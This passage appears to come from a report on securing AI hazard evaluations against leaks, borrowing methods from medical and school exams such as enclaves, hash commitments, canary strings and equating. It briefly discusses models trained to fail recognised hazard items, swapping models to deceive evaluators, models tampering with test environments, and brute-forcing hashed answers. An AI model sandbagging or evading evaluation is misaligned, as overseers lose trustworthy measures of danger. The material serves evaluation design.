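Google DeepMind announced the first use of this procedure on a private commercial model on 27 August 2026. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had used only public material: GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The new pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud.

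In one part of the pilot, AVERI, an independent institute for auditing AI, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains in public and private versions. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. In the other part, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the testers didn't see the weights.

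Trask and colleagues don't report Gemini's score, the number of prompts or the price. They estimate the extra computing at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from measurements in the pilot. They say the larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. An evaluator planning twelve runs a year would want to know how much of this work it had to repeat for each run.

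The protection was also weaker than the procedure describes. Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary parts that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the check in step 5 did not cover all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code, which would have been the surest way to know what the hashes stood for. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

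An enclave is supposed to be safe as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against the user. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which was also the developer AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. Google would still have had to cheat deliberately to see them, a much more serious step than forgetting to delete a log. But a sceptic who worries about deliberate cheating would want another company to provide the cloud, someone independent to check the attestation, and strong physical security. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD chips with inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so an independent attempt to break the system would be more informative than another demonstration by the same partners.

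The approach also has to work for larger models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The pilot's processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone would take at least 13 such processors, joined by encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues name supporting models of this size as their next goal. They also suggest that enclaves could help test models with strong hacking skills, because a model that tampered with its surroundings would change the hash and stop the machine. But the chip takes its measurements as the software loads, so catching a later change would require further measurements during the test.

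Even a perfect enclave protects questions only from the moment the evaluator uploads them, so it can't undo an earlier leak by someone who wrote or reviewed them. The AILuminate reserve had an advantage because no model had processed it and the suppliers had signed confidentiality agreements, but the evaluator still had to trust the suppliers. An enclave also doesn't show that the questions measure the right thing, or that the model performed as well as it could.

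The attestation may not show that the evaluator has tested the right model. It covers the software, and Trask and colleagues do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave matched those Google serves to customers. An evaluator could put a few hundred harmless questions to both the model in the enclave and the public one and compare the answers. To deceive the evaluator, a developer would then need a substitute that behaved like the real model on everything except the hazardous questions.

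A developer that sees neither the questions nor the answers also can't find mistakes in the marking, and it may not learn enough about a dangerous ability to remove it. The better the enclave hides the questions and answers, the more everyone else depends on the evaluator to write good questions and mark fairly.

### Letting outsiders look

NAEP faces the same difficulty, and Congress addressed it in the statute that governs the survey. Parents and other members of the public can ask in writing to see the questions, including secure ones. Officials must grant access within 45 days, in a secure setting that is convenient for both sides. Visitors may not copy or remove anything. They can complain to the National Assessment Governing Board, which must review the complaint and respond, and can change an item if the complaint is justified.

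The public's right to see the questions poses little risk to NAEP. A visitor might remember a few, but pupils don't receive individual scores, so they have little personal reason to cheat. In a hazard evaluation, a member of the public who asked to see the question bank might be someone the evaluator wants to keep away from it. The right would have to be limited to vetted reviewers, and someone would have to choose them.

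FrontierMath shows why such reviewers would be worth having. In June 2026, about a year and a half after the benchmark's launch, Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all. An expert who had picked ten problems at random would have drawn about four faulty ones on average, though recognising the faults would have been harder, since a typical problem takes a researcher several hours. These errors occurred even though expert mathematicians had written the problems carefully and a computer could check the answers. A hazard bank whose answers depend on practical laboratory knowledge could easily have as many errors, and fewer people would be able to notice them.

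The developer shouldn't choose the reviewers, and neither should the evaluator acting alone. A government agency could vet candidates for security while a scientific academy judged their expertise. Few people will meet both requirements, and many of the best-qualified virologists may already have advised an AI company or written questions for an evaluator. Publishing such connections would probably be more realistic than excluding everyone who has them.

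Reviewers should also pick the items themselves, at random, because an evaluator that picks them can show only its best work. If 30 items in a bank of 300 are faulty, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only three are faulty, the chance falls to 27%. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal a bank with many faults, but it can't show that every item is sound. For each sampled item, the reviewers would need the scoring rule, the model's full answers and the marks. They would also need a list of every run, including discarded ones, to check whether the evaluator had reported only the convenient ones.

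Every reviewer is another person who has read dangerous material. An evaluator could limit the harm by dividing the bank so that no reviewer sees questions about every step of an attack. Somebody still has to judge whether the questions cover the threat model, but that person could work from the blueprint and a count of questions per topic, without reading the questions themselves. The evaluator could also have reviewers work in a supervised room and ban copies, as NAEP does, and keep a record of who read which question to help trace a leak.

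Finally, the reviewers have to be able to publish an unwelcome conclusion. An evaluator has a good reason to remove dangerous details from the reviewers' report, but could misuse that power to remove criticism. One solution is to let the evaluator strike out technical content but not the reviewers' overall judgement, and to have an independent official settle disputes. A deadline like NAEP's 45 days would also help, because without one an evaluator could put off an inspection until the model had been on sale for a year.

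### Fixing the test in advance with a hash

Reviewers who examine a test after it was run need to know whether the evaluator has changed it. The evaluator might have corrected an embarrassing item, or moved the threshold once it knew the score. A *cryptographic commitment* lets reviewers detect such changes. Before the test, the evaluator puts the items, scoring rules and threshold in a file, computes the file's hash and publishes the hash. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Reviewers can later compute the hash of the file the evaluator shows them. If it matches the published hash, they can conclude that the file is unchanged, because nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

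The published hash doesn't contain the questions, but an outsider can still use it to recover a short, guessable text. Suppose an evaluator commits to a single answer, a whole-number temperature between 0 and 100 degrees. An outsider can hash all 101 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the evaluator can add a long random string to the text before hashing it and keep that string secret until the inspection. The outsider would then have to guess the string too, which is infeasible.

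Committing to each item separately lets a reviewer inspect only some of them. An evaluator with 300 items would publish a numbered list of 300 hashes, each computed from one item and its own random string. A reviewer could then pick 30 numbers and check those items without seeing the other 270, and the evaluator could not swap any of them.

A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed, but the file might have been full of bad questions from the start. An evaluator could also publish hashes of several versions and later reveal the one that suited it, so it should register a single commitment for each evaluation in a public place. The hash also doesn't show that the evaluator used the file. An enclave could help by hashing the prompts it ran and signing that hash together with the result.

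Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) uses hashes to let anyone run a test of dangerous knowledge without seeing the correct answers. The evaluator publishes the questions in plain text and the correct answers only as hashes. A developer runs its model on the questions, hashes the model's answers and counts the matches. The developer doesn't need to send its model to anyone, and an outsider with access to the same model can repeat the test.

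Adding a random string before hashing doesn't protect guessable answers here, because everyone who runs the test needs the string to hash answers in the same way, so it has to be public. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four guesses. The evaluator can choose a slow hash, but if each guess takes a second, an attacker can still try 10,000 answers in under three hours. Language models make this easier because they are good at producing plausible answers. Someone who wanted a dangerous fact that the test was meant to protect could ask a model for a thousand possible answers, most of them wrong, and use the published hash to find the right one.

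The method also requires answers that match character for character. "5 ml" and "5 millilitres" have unrelated hashes, so the evaluator has to prescribe a format and can't use the method to mark a description of a laboratory procedure. Errors in the answer key are hard to spot, because a model that answers correctly when the key is wrong appears to fail. The questions are also public, which risks contamination and misuse. Hashmarks are therefore best suited to questions that are safe to publish and have precise answers that are hard to guess, which probably excludes much of what a hazard evaluator most wants to ask.

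## Detecting leaked questions and responding

Security measures make leaks rarer, but some questions still get out. Exam programmes therefore also search candidates' answers for signs that someone saw the questions in advance, and they need rules for handling scores they no longer trust. The USMLE's investigation of cheating in Nepal shows both in unusual detail, because one candidate sued and the evidence went before a court.

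### The Nepal investigation

USMLE candidates can buy "recalls", questions that earlier candidates have written down from memory. Sellers on social media ask between $300 and $2,000 for them, according to The Hospitalist, though some of the material may be out of date or not from the USMLE. The programme has received more than 80 anonymous reports a year through its reporting app since 2021.

In early 2023, anonymous tips led the programme to ask NBME's statisticians to analyse results from Jordan, Nepal and Pakistan. Nepal's only test centre stood out because its candidates averaged 240 on Step 1 in 2022, while none of the more than 400 other centres averaged above 227. Its candidates were also among the fastest to answer. The number of people taking Step 1 there rose from 281 in 2019 to 662 in 2022, and in 2023 it reached nearly three and a half times the 2019 figure. Numbers rose most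 noticeably in the months before NBME added new questions, possibly because candidates wanted to sit the exam while the questions they had seen were still in use.

The statisticians then compared candidates' answers with one another and added two centres in India to the analysis. Most of the people with a suspicious number of matching wrong answers had taken the exam in Nepal. According to court documents reported by The Hospitalist, investigators also found online groups that shared large amounts of exam material. Some posts advised candidates to use all of their exam time to avoid looking suspicious.

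The high average alone proves little. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the average of 662 candidates has a standard error of less than one point, so luck can't explain a 13-point lead. But the centre might have attracted unusually well-prepared candidates, who would also answer quickly. Good preparation doesn't explain the rush before new questions arrived, or the identical mistakes, as easily.

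On 31 January 2024 the USMLE programme announced that it was invalidating scores. The decision covered 1,058 scores belonging to 832 people, of whom 618 lost one score, 202 lost two and 12 lost all three. Roughly 1,600 people took Step 1 at the centre in 2022 and 2023 alone, so the programme evidently did not cancel every result from there.

Latika Giri, one of the 832, said she had not cheated. In its email to her, NBME cited an extremely improbable similarity between her answers and those of people who took the same form at similar times, as well as unusually high performance and abnormal response times. MDedge's *Nepali IMG Sues NBME for Invalidating USMLE Scores in Cheating Scandal* reports that candidates had three choices. They could retake the exam or ask NBME to reconsider, which might take ten weeks, but either way they had to give up the right to sue. If they did nothing, the programme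 would bar them for three years.

Giri sued on 12 February, alleging discrimination and objecting that NBME had cancelled the scores before hearing from the candidates. On 23 February, Judge Christopher Cooper refused to restore the scores. He gave most weight to public safety, since people who had passed by fraud might soon be treating patients. He also found no sign that NBME had looked for cheating in Nepal because of ethnicity or national origin. He dismissed the whole case on 27 January 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), he held that Giri and a second plaintiff had signed away their claims, and that the discrimination claims would have failed anyway.

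No trial therefore tested NBME's statistics against an opposing expert. The retests would be the best evidence of how often the investigators were right, but neither NBME nor the USMLE programme appears to have published the results. The *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026), NBME's first, does not mention the case. Outsiders still can't tell how many of the 832 were honest.

### How statisticians look for preknowledge

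An *answer-similarity index* measures how much two people's answers match beyond what their abilities would predict. Two good candidates will both be right most of the time, so their matching correct answers are little evidence of a leak. Matching mistakes are more suspicious, since people who memorise the same faulty answer list will make the same errors. Suppose two candidates both miss the same 30 questions, each of which has three wrong options. If they choose among those options at random, they will agree about 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. A pair that agrees 24 times is more than five standard deviations above that average.

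Real indices account for some wrong options attracting more candidates than others. They also need a strict threshold, because a thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs, and a test that wrongly flags one honest pair in 10,000 would still flag about 50 honest pairs.

A *response-time model* predicts how long a particular candidate should take over a particular question. A common version is

ln T = β − τ + ε

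where T is the time taken, β reflects how long the question usually takes, τ is the candidate's usual speed and ε is random variation. Suppose the model predicts 72 seconds for a long case description, and ε has a standard deviation of 0.4. An answer in 15 seconds gives ln(15/72), or −1.57, which is almost four standard deviations below the prediction. One quick answer may be a guess, so investigators look for many answers that are both quick and correct. A candidate who follows the advice to use all the available time can defeat this method.

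Programmes also watch for questions that become easier over time. This works well only if a leak spreads widely. Suppose half of all candidates normally answer a question correctly, and 5% of the next 400 have seen it in advance. The expected proportion correct rises from 50% to 52.5%, an increase of only one standard error. If half of the 400 have seen it, the proportion rises to 75%, an increase of ten standard errors, which is easy to detect.

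The most direct method is to compare a candidate's results on old and new questions. After a cheating scandal in 2004, the administrators of Canada's medical qualifying exam knew which questions had circulated, so they compared each candidate's performance on those questions with their performance on the rest. J. Bryan Carmody, a doctor who writes about medical education, explained to The Hospitalist that an honest candidate should do about equally well on both.

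An evaluator can do the same with an AI model. Suppose a model gets 70% on 200 exposed items and 60% on 200 fresh items of equal difficulty. The standard error of the 10-point gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7 points. The gap is 2.1 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. That is decent evidence of a leak but far from proof. Chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one clean model out of 57, so an evaluator who checked 60 clean models should expect to accuse one of them wrongly. Halving the standard error would take 800 items of each kind.

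The gap also gives a rough estimate of how many items leaked. If the model answers every leaked item correctly and 60% of the others, a score of 70% on the 200 exposed items means that about 50 of them had leaked.

This comparison assumes that the exposed and fresh items are equally hard. If the fresh items are 5 points harder, half of a 10-point gap comes from difficulty rather than a leak. An evaluator can check by running both sets on older models that finished training before anyone outside saw the exposed items. If those models also score 5 points lower on the fresh set, the evaluator can subtract 5 points from the gap.

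### Which signs remain useful for AI

Shared mistakes are much weaker evidence against models than against people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on the second, against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

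At a 60% agreement rate, an ordinary pair of models with 30 shared errors would match on 18 of them. An index that assumed random choice would put even this ordinary pair three standard deviations above the expected number of matches. The problem may be worse in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly on a legal test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, the 24 matches that would incriminate two medical candidates would not be unusual for two models.

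A shared error is still evidence of a leak if no amount of reasoning would produce it. For example, if an answer key contains a misprint, a model that gives the misprinted answer has probably seen the key.

Response times are even less informative. A model's speed depends on the company's hardware, the number of other users and the length of the answer. A model that has memorized an answer may write a shorter explanation, but so may one that can easily solve the question.

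When an item becomes easier, it is also hard to tell whether it has leaked, because new models are usually better than old ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes a statistical model in which exposure also reduces an item's discrimination, since a weak model that has seen the item can do as well as a strong one. An evaluator could in principle watch for this drop, but a few dozen models are too few to estimate discrimination reliably.

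Anonymous tips, which started the Nepal investigation, should work just as well for AI tests. Staff at AI companies, question writers and contractors may know about a leak long before it shows up in scores. The complaint about FrontierMath came from a contractor. A tip line would cost an evaluator very little.

Models also sometimes recite what they were trained on, a kind of evidence that people rarely produce. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Each model received some solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Across all the runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, and copied a misspelling ("examble")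 from one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the set.

Recitation like this is close to proof that the test was in the training data, although it doesn't show that anyone put it there on purpose. A failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the test was absent, because many companies don't give outsiders their base models, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to repeat it word for word.

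In tests of AI agents, an evaluator can check whether a model states scoring rules that were hidden from it. The same researchers ran the Chinese model Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. While working, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the newer model did so on 34 of 66 tasks and its predecessor on 6. In one task, which asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the newer model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, though the instructions had specified none. It could have guessed these, since harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges. The difference between the two models is stronger evidence, although another AI system did the counting.

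### Comparing scores on fresh questions

Comparing old and new questions is the exam method that suits AI best. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known early example, GSM1k, which was built to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote 2,108 new problems without using language models. A second group solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. After further checks and matching the size of the answers to GSM8K's, they had 1,205 problems.

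They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved about four problems each in 15 minutes from either set. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the fresh problems, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought these models had probably learned to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the test. Even Phi-2, which did 6% worse, solved more than half of the fresh problems. So evidence of a leak doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, which matters a great deal when the ability is dangerous.

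Those models are long out of date, but recent comparisons have found larger drops. MaxxBench (2026) makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks from an existing test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, these drops are roughly two to two and a half times their standard errors, if we treat the two sets as independent. The changes may also have made the tasks harder. Results from an older model that had never seen the originals, like those for GSM1k, would help to show whether they did.

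An evaluator can test its detection method by creating a leak on purpose. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes how to do this with the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. The researchers trained three small models on 660 of the questions and kept the other 659 out of the training data, so they knew exactly what had leaked. They also made a reworded version of every question, with the same numbers and answers. A hazard evaluator could do this with harmless questions and an open-weight model on its own computers. If the method misses a planted leak, the evaluator shouldn't rely on it to clear a commercial model.

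A model may have already seen the material behind a new question. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. Nobody has leaked the questions, but the reports are in the training data, and a search for copied text finds nothing because the wording is new. This doesn't spoil a hazard score that is meant to show whether a model can supply a dangerous fact, since it doesn't matter where the model learned it. But remembering one published case is poor evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar laboratory problems.

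Items are also no longer fresh once an evaluator sends them to a company's servers. Zhang and colleagues kept back a few finished problems in case the companies they tested stored the rest. A hazard evaluator should keep a similar reserve, large enough to detect a score gap that would change its conclusion.

### Canary strings

A *canary string* is a long random sequence of characters that a test's makers put in every file containing its questions. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Evaluators can also give a model the first half and ask for the rest. If the missing half is 16 random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), the chance of guessing it is about one in 18 billion billion, so a model that completes it has almost certainly seen the string.

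A model that can complete a test's canary string wasn't necessarily trained on the questions, because people may have quoted the string in an article about the test. Failing to complete the string doesn't rule out that training either, since models don't retain most of the text that appears only once in their training data, and a developer can train a model not to repeat the string.

The filter is voluntary, and it works only if the string stays attached to the question. Someone who copies a question into a forum will probably leave the string out. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that removing exact copies of a test still leaves paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data, any of which can lead a model to the answer. These are also unlikely to contain the string.

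With secret tests, the main risk is that a company will log the evaluator's prompts, but evaluators usually leave the canary string out of them. Including it would let an honest company filter its logs, but would also reveal that a test was under way and make deliberate low scoring easier. Canaries are more useful inside the evaluator's own organisation. The evaluator can put a different string in each reviewer's copy of the question bank, and if one turns up online, it will know whose copy leaked.

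### What to do with a suspect score

Under USMLE's *Policies and Procedures Regarding Irregular Behavior* (2025), a good-faith doubt about a score can lead to a separate procedure from the one for misconduct. If there is no direct evidence of misconduct, such as a video, a committee can find against someone only if it decides that misconduct is more likely than not. A finding stays on the person's record permanently. Separate procedures would also suit AI evaluators, who will seldom be able to prove what a developer did with its logs. They could withdraw a score as unreliable without accusing anyone of cheating.

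The mildest response is to *retire* the leaked items, which protects future tests but doesn't correct past scores. The evaluator can correct those by *rescoring* the test, though the result can depend on the method. In the earlier example, the model got 140 of 200 exposed items right. Suppose the evaluator knows which 50 leaked.

| Treatment of the 50 leaked items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
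| Count them as usual | 140 / 200 | 70% |
| Mark them all wrong | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| Leave them out | 90 / 150 | 60% |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked leaked items wrong, which cut ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average over 20 tests from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models. That penalty is reasonable in a competition, where nobody should gain from a leak. In a hazard test it would be a serious mistake, because it scores a model as if it could answer none of the leaked items. If stronger safeguards apply from 55%, the model in the table would not receive them. Leaving out the leaked items gives a fairer estimate, provided they were about as hard as the rest.

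The evaluator often won't know which items leaked. It can then use only the 200 fresh items, on which the model scored 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. The evaluator should report that this result doesn't establish whether the model is above the threshold.

The programme can also *invalidate* the score. When the USMLE does this, the candidate can't use the pass to get a licence, so the public is protected while the programme investigates. Invalidating a high hazard score may have the opposite effect. If a company may release its model unless a test shows danger, cancelling the result that showed danger allows the release. Judge Cooper's public-safety argument supported cancelling the doctors' scores, but in a hazard evaluation it supports keeping the safeguards in place until there is a better result.

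That result would normally come from a retest, which is much easier to arrange for a model than for a doctor. Giri's lawyers complained that all three options would keep graduates out of medicine for at least a year. An evaluator with a reserve of fresh items can retest a model the next day. A doctor may also have learned more medicine before the retest, whereas a model stays the same unless its developer changes it, so the evaluator needs to confirm that it is testing the same version.

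### When a leak hides a danger

A leak usually raises the score, so the error it causes in a hazard test is typically a false alarm. The company may have to delay or restrict a model unnecessarily, but the public is no less safe. The alarm may even be partly right, because a model that has memorised the answer to a dangerous question can give it to a user even if it couldn't have worked it out.

Sometimes, though, a leak makes a model look safer than it is. Even if its developer has not trained it to fail, memorised answers can lower its score when the evaluator changes the questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an earlier finding that Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after testers edited the task to contradict it. A model that does this may fail a modified hazard task that it is capable of solving. Evaluators who want to measure ability after a leak should therefore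 write new tasks instead of modifying the old ones.

An inflated score can also mislead people about later models. Suppose a model scores 70% because of a leak, and a year of public use produces no harm. People may conclude that 70% is a safe level and see no reason for concern when the next model scores 70% on ability alone. Leaked items shared by two versions of a test can similarly distort the trend between them.

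Finally, a developer whose model has done alarmingly well on a hazard test may welcome the suspicion of a leak, because it is a reason to disregard the score. The developer may be right about the leak, and it knows more about its training data than anyone else. An evaluator should ask it for evidence, such as the leaked items in its training data, and should keep acting on the original score until the model has been tested on new questions.

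## Putting different versions on one scale

Replacing leaked questions creates a new test, which may be easier or harder than the old one. Suppose a model scored 60% last year and its successor scores 66% on the new test. The increase could reflect greater knowledge or easier questions.

Exam programmes constantly face this problem because they need many forms to keep questions secret. *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), a teaching module for test makers, gives the example of the SAT, which introduced a new form at every national test date so that nobody had seen the questions. But item writers can't make two forms exactly equally hard, so people who get the easier form may have an advantage.

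*Equating* adjusts scores for these unintended differences in difficulty. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces it to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. The test's makers assigned items to several forms at random, discarded the forms that turned out too easy or too hard, and treated scores on the rest as interchangeable. A hazard evaluator who relied on random assignment alone would need very long forms. If the evaluator drew two sets of 100 questions from a large bank, and a model could answer 60% of the bank, the difference between the model's two scores would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is more than the gain in the example above.

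### When two scores are interchangeable

Moses lists six requirements for equating. The two forms must measure the same construct, and the programme must give them under the same conditions, such as the same instructions and time limits. The forms must also be highly and equally reliable.

Another requirement, *equity*, is that no candidate should have a reason to prefer one form. Forms that differ in reliability violate this requirement. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and a candidate would score 50 on average. The candidate has about a 2% chance of passing a form with a typical error of 5 points, but a 16% chance on a form with a typical error of 10 points, so weak candidates have a reason to prefer the less reliable form. In a hazard test, so does a developer whose model is slightly above the threshold.

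*Symmetry* means that the conversion works in both directions. If 24 on form X equals 23 on form Y, then 23 on Y must convert back to 24 on X. Ordinary statistical prediction isn't symmetric. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.8, candidates who are two standard deviations above average on the first are predicted to be 1.6 above average on the second. Predicting backwards from 1.6 gives 1.28, not the original 2.

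Finally, the conversion must be the same in every population. If the programme gets one conversion table from men's scores and a different one from women's, the forms differ in more than difficulty.

No real pair of forms meets all six requirements perfectly, and Moses describes them as aspirations. A weaker *linking* is still possible between tests that clearly fail them. For example, college admissions offices use a *concordance*, a table of roughly corresponding SAT and ACT scores. The two tests cover similar but not identical material, so the table describes the students whose scores went into it and may be wrong for some groups of those students. Moses cites a recommendation to make such tables only when the two scores correlate at 0.866 or higher, because at 0.866 knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other.

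*Vertical scaling* links tests of increasing difficulty. College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017) describes a common scale for the SAT and its versions for younger students, which lets teachers follow a pupil's progress from grade 8 onwards. An AI evaluator who keeps writing harder tests for stronger models needs a similar scale. But the amount of growth measured depends partly on how the scale is built, so two evaluators with the same data could report different rates of progress.

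### Telling a better group from an easier form

The most direct way to compare two forms is to give both to the same people, so that ability is the same on each. But people may be tired by the second test or have learned something from the first. A programme can instead split a large group at random and give each half a different form, as College Board did for the SAT after its 2016 redesign. This needs more candidates, and if one of the forms is old, some candidates may have seen it.

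When different groups take the two forms, the programme can use *anchor items*, which both groups answer. The SAT used an anchor as early as 1941 and still equated with them until its 2016 redesign. Suppose group 1 takes form X this year and group 2 takes form Y next year. Both groups also take a separate 12-item anchor test, which doesn't count towards their scores.

| | Mean on own form | Standard deviation | Anchor mean | Anchor standard deviation |
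|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (form X) | 24 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Group 2 (form Y) | 26 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

*Chained linear equating* converts a score on X to the anchor's scale, using group 1's results, and then from the anchor to Y, using group 2's:

anchor score = 7 + (X − 24) × 2/6

Y = 26 + (anchor score − 8) × 6/2

A score of 24 on X is average for group 1, so it corresponds to that group's average of 7 on the anchor. In group 2, a 7 on the anchor is one point, or half a standard deviation, below average. Half a standard deviation on form Y is 3 points, and 26 − 3 = 23. So a 24 on X equals a 23 on Y.

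Form Y was therefore one point harder. Group 2's average was only 2 points higher than group 1's, but group 1 would have averaged 23 on form Y, so the true gain is 3 points.

This result assumes that the relationship between each form and the anchor is the same in both groups. Other methods make different assumptions. According to Moses, chained methods are less biased when the groups differ a lot in ability, as successive generations of AI models usually do.

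### When the anchor leaks

Anchor items have to appear at least twice, which gives candidates more chances to share them. Suppose three of the 12 anchor items leak before group 2 takes the test. Group 2 would normally answer each leaked item correctly two-thirds of the time. Now everyone gets them right, so each leaked item adds a third of a point and the group's mean anchor score rises from 8 to 9.

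If the spread of anchor scores stays the same, a 7 on the anchor is now one standard deviation below group 2's average. The conversion gives 26 − 6 = 20, and the apparent gain doubles from 3 points to 6, even though none of the questions on form Y leaked. The error is this large because the estimated gain is calculated entirely from the anchor, as the difference between the two anchor means multiplied by 3 to convert it to form Y's scale.

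In a hazard test, the same error would move the danger threshold. Suppose an evaluator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 24 or more on form X. The equivalent threshold on form Y is 23, but the leak would lower it to 20, so some models would get safeguards they don't need. A developer could also raise the threshold. If group 2 consisted of one developer's models, and the developer had trained them to fail three anchor items it recognised, the anchor mean would drop to 6 and the threshold on form Y would rise to 29.

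Programmes look for *anchor drift* by checking whether each anchor item's difficulty has changed in line with the others. In the example, the nine secure items rise from about 58% correct in group 1 to 67% in group 2, while the leaked ones jump to 100%. With thousands of candidates, the jump is obvious, and the programme can drop those items and equate again. With only five AI models, the jump could be chance. If each model has a two-thirds chance of answering an item correctly, all five will get it right 13% of the time without any leak, so the evaluator should expect one or two such items in a clean anchor of 12.

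Doubling the anchor from 12 items to 24 would roughly halve the error added by the same three leaks. Moses gives the traditional minimum as 20 items or 20% of the test, and recommends that the anchor cover the same material as the full test at a similar average difficulty. But the evaluator has to show each extra anchor item again. An evaluator that treats items as exposed once a company has logged them can't safely use any anchor item on two of that company's commercial models.

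Errors also build up over a series of forms. If each new form is equated only to the one before, and each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error after nine links is 3 points. Researchers found that the SAT's scale had drifted between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's statisticians linked each new form to four old ones, which made a bad link easier to spot and reduced its effect.

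### Scoring from item statistics

A programme can also link forms through item response theory. When it calibrates two forms separately, each calibration normally puts zero at the average ability of its own group. The anchor items show how far apart the two zeros are. Suppose three anchor items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the first calibration, and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. The items haven't changed, so group 2 must be half a unit more able on average, and the programme adds 0.5 to every ability and difficulty from the second calibration. If the units also differ in size, it multiplies by a constant first. Alternatively, it can analyse both groups' answers together, which puts everything on one scale.

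College Board builds a new digital SAT form for every student, so it has to score forms that nobody has taken before. It has little choice but to use item statistics from pretesting. Moses calls this *pre-equating* and usually advises against it, because an item's difficulty may change when it appears in a new place or among different questions.

The USMLE also adjusts for the difficulty of its forms, so a candidate with a harder form needs fewer correct answers to pass. In licensing exams, the conversion has to be most accurate around the pass mark. A 3-point error in the best candidates' scores doesn't change who is licensed, but the same error at the pass mark could license someone who should have failed. A hazard evaluator can likewise tolerate a poor conversion for models that score far from its threshold.

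### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP's long-term trend depends on measuring small changes, and in 1986 a measurement problem looked like a national decline in reading. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) describe a substantial drop in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. They ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they couldn't estimate from their data the effect of changes NAEP had made to the assessment between the two years.

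The Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts. According to Rothman's *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (1988), the panel found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. Most of the panel thought such changes had hurt the weakest pupils, and that the 1984 results might have been unusually high. Jeanne Chall, a reading specialist at Harvard, argued instead that reading really had declined, partly because schools were teaching less phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so large a drop in two years.

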